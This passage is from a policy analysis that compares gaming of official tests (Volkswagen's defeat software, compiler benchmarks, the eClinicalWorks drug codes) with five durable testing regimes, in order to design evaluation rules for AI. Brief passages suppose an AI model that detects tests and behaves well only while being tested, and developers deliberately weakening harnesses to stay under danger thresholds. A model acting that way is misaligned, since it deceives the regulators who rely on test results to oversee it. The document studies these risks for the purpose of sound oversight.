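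Here too, an independent laboratory with the same compiler would have got the same inflated score. The problem was using the same programs for years. A program that compiler engineers had never seen would have been a useful second check, because an optimisation that depended on xalancbmk would not have sped it up.

### Fraud, loopholes and ordinary design

These cases range from crime to good engineering. A regulator can sort them by asking whether the manufacturer's change broke a rule and whether it improved the product outside the test.

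| Change | Did it break a rule? | Did it help outside the test? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's software | Yes, as the company admitted | No | Fraud |
| 16 typed-in drug codes | Yes, according to the US government | Only for those drugs | Alleged fraud |
| Favourable preparation of cars | Often not | No | Loophole |
| Dimming for fast scenes | Apparently not | A little | Lawful loophole, though LG disputes this |
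| Intel's compiler optimisation | Yes, as SPEC interpreted its rules | Rarely | Breach of the benchmark's rules |
| Better exhaust treatment | No | Yes | Ordinary design |

A manufacturer's intent matters for punishment, but it is a poor guide to how misleading a test has become. The gap between official and real-world fuel figures affected cars across the industry, and much of it came from practices that the rules allowed. A law that only punished fraud would not have covered those practices. Regulators also need evidence from inside a company to prove intent, but they can retest a product under slightly different conditions to see whether it does worse.

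SPEC's standard of "narrow applicability" is useful because it depends on what an optimisation does, so SPEC did not have to prove what Intel's engineers were thinking. An AI regulator could apply a similar standard to a model that scored well with the official tools but poorly when those tools were renamed. The regulator would disregard the part of the score that was lost when the names changed, and would accuse the developer of cheating only if it had further evidence.

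### How far the comparison holds for AI

Developers would know a public reference harness in advance, as carmakers knew the driving cycle, and this is the most important similarity between the two. The history of car testing suggests that most of the resulting tuning would be lawful and gradual. It also suggests that regulators should decide who sets each detail of a test, since carmakers gained so much from details the driving cycle left open. For an AI test, those details include the token budget, the number of attempts and the amount of computer memory.

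Carmakers had a reason to report bad results when those results set the starting point for their later targets. This closely parallels a danger threshold, which gives an AI developer a reason to report bad results on a test for dangerous abilities. The Commission could solve this problem by using the measured values instead of the reported ones. An AI regulator could prevent false reporting by running the test itself, but that would not prevent under-elicitation.

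AI models are much cheaper to test than cars. The European Court of Auditors expected the high cost of laboratory and on-road tests to limit independent testing. An attempt at an AI task often costs $10 or less, so a regulator can afford to run hundreds of attempts and vary the harness and the tasks. Varying them would have caught the typed-in drug codes, and probably the dimming feature and the compiler optimisation.

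Changing a test's format would be less effective against a model that detects tests, as Volkswagen's software did. That software looked for a particular pattern of driving, so testing the cars on an ordinary road was enough to defeat it. An AI model may still recognise a test in a new format from the content of the task, and could then behave well only while it is being tested.

Investigators would also have less evidence. Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software, discuss it with managers and maintain it for years, and the Department of Justice could describe a meeting at which, it alleged, an executive approved the plan. A model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, and there might be no separate piece of code to read. The regulator would have to rely on differences in the model's behaviour, and the case would often not meet the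 legal definition of fraud.

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that cars have a simple second measure. Anyone can compare the fuel a car burns with the distance it travels, and the EU now collects those figures from millions of vehicles. For everyday software work, a developer could perhaps report how often customers keep the code a model writes. Nothing similar exists for dangerous abilities, because most customers never ask for help with a cyberattack and safeguards should stop those who do. Regulators would therefore have to test the model again in a different harness to get a second measure.

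AI regulators would also have to work faster than the car regulators did. Volkswagen resisted for 18 months after road tests revealed the difference between its cars' laboratory and road emissions, and kept selling the cars in the meantime. A leading AI model may be out of date in less time than that, so the regulator would need the power to demand logs and an explanation within weeks of finding a gap.

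## Official tests that stayed useful in other fields

Some shared tests have held up much better than the old European driving cycle. Regulators and buyers still rely on them for face recognition, encryption software, air monitors, AI hardware and large banks, and the newest dates from 2018. All five have had failures. They vary in how much they standardise, and most standardise less than a required AI harness would.

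### Face recognition on hidden photographs

NIST's face recognition tests are free and open to any organisation worldwide, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) explains how developers enter one of them. The developer signs an agreement and adapts its software to a published interface, a fixed set of commands that NIST's program uses to pass in images and collect results. The developer then runs the software through a checking package, encrypts the resulting file and sends NIST a link. NIST runs the software on images that it withholds from developers.

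When the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, it returns a similarity score. NIST sets the cut-off for each product so that a fixed, very small share of pairs showing different people, such as one in a million, count as matches. It then measures how often the product rejects two photographs of the same person. A developer therefore can't improve its result by choosing a more lenient cut-off.

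Developers could still learn something about the hidden images by submitting many versions and watching the published scores. NIST usually accepts one submission from each developer every four months. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the limit is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and save computing power.

In NIST's tests, the best software failed to find the right person in about 4 percent of searches of a large database in 2014, and in about 0.2 percent by 2018. Tuning to the test is unlikely to explain a twentyfold drop on images that developers could not see. The common test also let NIST compare error rates across racial groups, information that buyers could not easily get from companies. In 2019, NIST reported that many products wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although the best products showed much smaller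 differences.

NIST has changed the schedule of its facial recognition tests as the technology improved. It used to hold them every two to four years, but in 2017, after companies asked for more frequent results, it began accepting software at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Companies still take part. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a recent round with two new entrants and half a dozen returning ones.

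The main weakness is that the test differs from the product in use. ID Tech Wire (2024) notes that the results cover prototypes, and that real databases contain rotated images and photographs showing several people, which can change the error rate. NIST also stresses that a person should review any match used in an investigation. US police have wrongly arrested several people after false matches, and a low error rate in the laboratory would not stop officers from trusting a match made from a blurred camera image.

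NIST sets the images, the interface and the scoring but leaves everything inside the software to the developer. The equivalent in AI testing would be for each company to bring its own model and harness. These tests are therefore good evidence for using an outside tester with hidden tasks, an approach NIST has carried over to its new AI platform, but not for requiring a single harness.

### New questions for encryption software

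NIST and its Canadian counterpart have validated encryption software since July 1995. Vendors have a strong reason to take part, because US federal agencies must use validated products to protect sensitive data. Accredited private laboratories do the testing.

The vendor first declares which encryption methods and options its product supports. *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators* (2022) describes how a program then generates matching test cases. The product computes the answers, and NIST's server checks them and reports the result. The product stays with the vendor or the laboratory, so NIST sees only its inputs and outputs.

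Vendors can practise on a demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate, according to NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*. Practice does little harm because the official server generates new cases. AES, a common encryption method, combines a 128-bit block of data with a key of at least 128 bits, so there are at least 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs. A vendor can't store that many answers, the way eClinicalWorks allegedly did with 16 drug codes, so the only practical way to pass is to implement AES correctly.

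Early results suggest that the tests found real mistakes. In a survey of its first several hundred validations, the programme reported security flaws in about a quarter of the implementations submitted. Automation has since made testing faster. NIST's *ACVP Protocol* (2024) presents automation as a way to keep up with the industry's development cycles, so that vendors can get repaired products validated and delivered sooner.

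A correct answer can still come from an insecure product. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a software library by the chipmaker Infineon. The library created keys for RSA, a method whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that make up a public key. To save time, it built each prime in a special form:

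*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

*M* is a fixed product of small primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and only *k* and *a* are random. For the shortest keys, a prime 256 bits long contained only about 99 bits of randomness. The form also left a mark on the public key *N*, the product of two such primes. If the second prime used *b* in place of *a*, then

*N* ≡ 65537ᵃ⁺ᵇ (mod *M*)

Anyone could check a public key for this pattern in a fraction of a second. The researchers estimated that breaking a vulnerable 2,048-bit key, a common length at the time, would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing power. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

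Products with the flaw had held security certificates for years. The numbers were real primes and the keys worked, so a test that checked only for correct answers could not detect the flaw. The weakness was in how the library chose the primes, which a tester could see only by reading the code or comparing many keys. Some of the products had also passed a separate certification in which laboratories examine the design, and those laboratories also missed the flaw.

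The validation programme also can't protect users from a mistake in the standard itself. NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 and withdrew it in 2014, after reports that the National Security Agency might have planted a secret weakness in it. A vendor that implemented the generator perfectly would have passed the test and still sold a suspect product. Similarly, if an official harness had a bad design choice, testers could follow it exactly and all get the wrong result.

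### Air monitors that agree with a reference

US air quality law sets a reference method for measuring particles in the air and accepts other instruments whose results agree with it. In the reference method, a pump draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory weighs the filter before and after. This is slow and takes a lot of work, so many agencies prefer continuous monitors, which can report every hour. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must designate a monitor as equivalent before an agency can use it to check whether an area meets the legal limits.

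The maker runs the new monitor beside reference samplers at several sites, in the seasons that the rules specify. EPA's *Test procedure for Class II and Class III methods* requires the two sets of measurements to agree at each site, so a good result in dry air cannot make up for a bad one in humid air. The maker fits a straight line to the paired measurements:

new monitor = *a* + *b* × reference

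The slope *b* would be 1 and the intercept *a* would be 0 if the two agreed perfectly on average. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) sets these limits for a continuous monitor of coarse particles, in micrograms per cubic metre:

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Slope *b* | Between 0.88 and 1.12 |
| Lowest intercept *a* | −7.0 or 70.50 − 82.93*b*, whichever is higher |
| Highest intercept *a* | 7.0 or 70.50 − 61.16*b*, whichever is lower |
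| Correlation | At least 0.93 if the CCV is 0.4 or less, rising to 0.95 if it is 0.5 or more |

The CCV is the standard deviation of the concentrations divided by their average. When concentrations vary a lot during the test, the readings from two instruments correlate more easily, so the rule requires a higher correlation. The limits for fine particles are tighter, with a slope within 0.10 of 1 and an intercept within 2 micrograms of zero.

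The intercept limits depend on the slope, so a maker can't use up both tolerances in the same direction. A monitor with a slope of 1.10 reads high, so its intercept can be at most 70.50 − 61.16 × 1.10, or about 3.2. One with a slope of 0.90 reads low, so its intercept can be no lower than about −4.1.

Even so, the permitted gap is wide. When the reference method measures 50 micrograms, the first monitor would read about 58 on average and the second about 41. If the legal limit were 50, two approved monitors in the same air could lead to opposite decisions. A regulator that accepted alternative AI harnesses on similar terms would face the same problem with models that score near a threshold.

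The slope and intercept limits date from 2007 and were still in force in June 2026, as eCFR's *Figure C-2 to Subpart C of Part 53* shows. They have lasted partly because the tests still measure the same thing, the mass of dust. AI models change too quickly for a regulator to leave its tolerances unchanged for 19 years.

An approved monitor can later disagree with the reference method. After its approval, the Teledyne T640, a popular continuous monitor, tended to read higher than reference samplers across much of the country. Teledyne changed how the instrument calculated its readings in 2023, and the EPA corrected several years of stored data in 2024. Agencies could measure the error because they had kept some reference samplers running beside the newer monitors. The current rules, reproduced by J. J. Keller, let a manufacturer propose a better factory calibration in writing, with reasons,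 and the evidence required depends on the size of the change.

### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf measures how quickly computer systems train and run AI models. Companies and universities launched it in 2018. The industry consortium MLCommons now runs it and usually publishes two rounds of results a year for each main suite. Chipmakers use the scores in their advertising, so they have good reason to tune their systems.

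Companies can enter a closed or an open division. In the closed division, everyone must run an equivalent version of the same AI model on the same data, so the scores can be compared. In tests that run an already trained model, software from MLCommons sends the requests and records how quickly the system answers. The answers must also be nearly as accurate as a reference version's, typically at least 99 percent as accurate, so a company can't gain speed by giving up much accuracy. In the open division, a company can change or retrain the model but must describe what it did. This lets companies show improvements that the closed rules would forbid, but readers can't safely compare two open results.

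MLPerf entrants run the tests on their own machines, which would normally be a serious weakness. To compensate, MLPerf requires them to submit their code and logs, which rival companies examine before publication. Some entries are also audited. The rules ban systems that detect the benchmark and treat it differently from other work, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. Rivals are good at reviewing entries because they know the usual tricks and lose sales if a competitor uses one undetected.

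The scores still reflect how much engineering effort a company puts into the test. A chip's score often improves from one round to the next because its maker wrote faster software, and a small company with an equally good chip may not be able to afford the same work. Companies also choose which tests to enter and can skip those they would do badly on. MLCommons keeps the suite current by replacing old tests. In 2025, for example, it replaced a training test based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, with one based on Llama 3.1 405B.

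The closed division compares machines by holding the AI model constant, whereas a harness rule would compare models by holding the software around them constant. MLPerf's use of two divisions is the more useful precedent, because it resembles the proposal to report an official score beside a best one. MLPerf labels each result with its division, but a company can choose to enter only one. A regulator looking for dangerous abilities would have to require both scores.

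### One set of models for every large bank

Each year, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Of the five regimes, this is the closest to a required harness, because the Fed runs every bank's data through the same models and the results have legal consequences.

The US government first stress-tested banks in 2009, during the financial crisis. Fed governor Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time, recalls in a 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, that investors did not trust the banks' own accounts of their losses. The government tested 19 institutions and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of the ten found private money within six months.

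The current process starts with a scenario that sets out how unemployment, house prices and other conditions would change. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments. As the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains, 21 component models then project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. They assume that the bank does not shrink, so it can't pass by planning to stop lending. The result is a path for its capital ratio, the shareholders' money available to absorb losses as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The bank then has to hold an extra buffer:

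buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The buffer can't be less than 2.5 percent. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12 to 9 percent and its planned dividends equal 0.6 percent, the buffer is 3.6 percent. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, that comes to $36 billion.

The Fed wants its models to be consistent across banks and simple where possible, and it acknowledges that such models can't capture every feature of every bank. The largest banks must also run the scenario through their own models. Those results show supervisors how well a bank understands its risks, but they do not set the buffer.

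Since 2009, the tested banks have more than doubled their capital ratios and added over $1 trillion in common equity. The stress test accounts for only part of the increase, because regulators introduced several other capital requirements in the same period. Barr, who supports the test, also credits it with improving how banks measure and manage their risks.

Banks have found ways to improve their test results without becoming much safer. In the late 2010s, some bought what Barr calls "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank could not have relied on them, because renewing them would have become far too expensive as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt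 with the practice.

A stress test that relies on one main scenario can also miss the risk that makes a bank fail. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its investments. The bank was not yet subject to the Fed's stress test, but the test might well have missed the problem anyway, because the main scenarios of that period assumed falling rates. The Fed has since tried extra scenarios that do not affect capital requirements, including one that combines recession with high inflation.

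### Whether to publish the models

For years, the Fed told banks roughly how its stress-test models worked but didn't give them enough detail to reproduce the results. In 2019, it began to publish more, including the key variables in each model. Some of those it consulted had asked for more detail, while others warned that firms could reverse-engineer the test. Critics of disclosure also feared that banks would copy the Fed's models and neglect their own.

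An earlier American test partly supports the critics. Before the crisis, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tied their capital requirements to a fully published stress test. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined how the test treated 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found that the regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force. The assumed fall in house prices was also too small. The government had to take control of both companies in 2008. Publication alone did not cause the test to fail, since a secret model that nobody updated could have failed in the same way.

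In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Fed over the lack of openness in its stress tests, and the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its stress-test models. In October 2025, it published the models' full documentation, including equations and coefficients. It proposed to do so every year and to invite comments on each year's scenario and on any important change to the models. The Fed argued that outside experts could then improve the models, banks could plan better, and investors could judge the banks' risks more accurately.

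Barr voted against the package. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warns of gaming and makes several other objections that would also apply to a public AI harness:

- Banks would object to errors that raise their requirements and keep quiet about errors that lower them.
- Annual consultation would slow down changes to the models.
- Banks would invest less in their own risk models, leading to a "model monoculture".
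- The Fed could not make the models secret again if disclosure turned out badly.

Barr also calculated that the proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its income model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

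The first effects were mixed. In February 2026, the Fed froze the banks' buffers until 2027 so it could consider public comments on the models (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation that the dissent had predicted. A one-year pause during a change of system is weak evidence of permanent stagnation, but it left banks with requirements based on old data.

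Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any year since the 2020 reform. The models had barely changed, so the smaller fall may reflect stronger banks or an easier scenario. Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards.

On 30 September 2026, the Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one, with Barr against. They closely follow the proposals, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. From 2028, it will also base the buffer on the average of the last two tests. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly movement in capital requirements by about half.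 Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are three years' results, the average moves by

(*x*₂ + *x*₃)/2 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 = (*x*₃ − *x*₁)/2

If the results vary independently from year to year, averaging halves the typical change. But it also halves the effect of a sudden rise in risk on the buffer in the first year. That would be a poor trade-off in a test for dangerous AI abilities, where a sudden jump is what the regulator most needs to catch.

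Barr would prefer to separate the stress test from capital requirements and raise those requirements by a fixed rule instead. The Fed could then keep its models private and change them quickly, because the results would no longer directly set a bank's legal duties. But the requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely. An AI regulator could similarly use a stable public test for legal thresholds and a flexible private one to decide which models need a closer look.

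### What the five regimes have in common

| Regime | Who runs the test | What is secret | How often it changes | Are alternatives allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | NIST | The images | NIST adds new image sets from time to time | Any software that fits the interface |
| Encryption | Accredited laboratories, with NIST's server | The official test cases until the server issues them | New cases in each test | Any implementation that gives correct answers |
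| Air monitors | The maker, with EPA approval | Nothing important | Slope and intercept limits unchanged since 2007 | Any monitor that agrees with the reference |
| MLPerf | The entrants, with review by rivals | Little, once results are out | Usually two rounds a year, with some new tasks | Yes, in the open division |
| Bank stress tests | The Federal Reserve | Model details, until October 2025 | New scenario each year | Banks' own models, but not to set the buffer |

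In all five, the seller does not have the final say on its own result, because an outsider runs the test, checks the answers, approves the evidence or reviews the code. The eClinicalWorks case suggests that these outside checks are not always enough.

Four of the regimes also use conditions that companies can't fully rehearse. NIST hides its photographs and generates new encryption cases, the Fed writes a new scenario each year, and air monitors have to work in real weather. MLPerf is the exception, which relies instead on public code and scrutiny from competitors. The Fed's new consultation process will make its scenarios easier to prepare for, so the stress test may become a second exception.

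The regimes mostly standardise a product's inputs and how its outputs are judged, and let the maker decide how it works inside. MLPerf's closed division and the Fed's models fix more, but each operates alongside a less restrictive alternative. An equivalent rule for AI would fix the tasks, the scoring and the connection to the tester's computers, and let developers use their own harnesses. This would work better for comparing products than for comparing models, and a developer that wanted a low score could use a weak harness. Face recognition companies don't have that motive, because they all want to score well.

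Each regime also has a body that can revise the test, though the air rules show that a test of something stable may need few revisions. Second measurements also helped. Reference samplers exposed the error in the T640, and outside researchers found ROCA by studying keys that certified products had generated.

The five tests in this comparison were chosen because they survived, so they can't prove that any of these features made them last. If 80 percent of all official tests had an outside checker and it made no difference, five tests picked at random would all have one about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The regimes also had other advantages, such as government money or customers who needed the results. A test can also last without being accurate, as the old European driving cycle did for more than 25 years. Better evidence would come from listing all the official tests that began in a given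 period, including those that regulators abandoned, and comparing how often tests with and without each feature became misleading.
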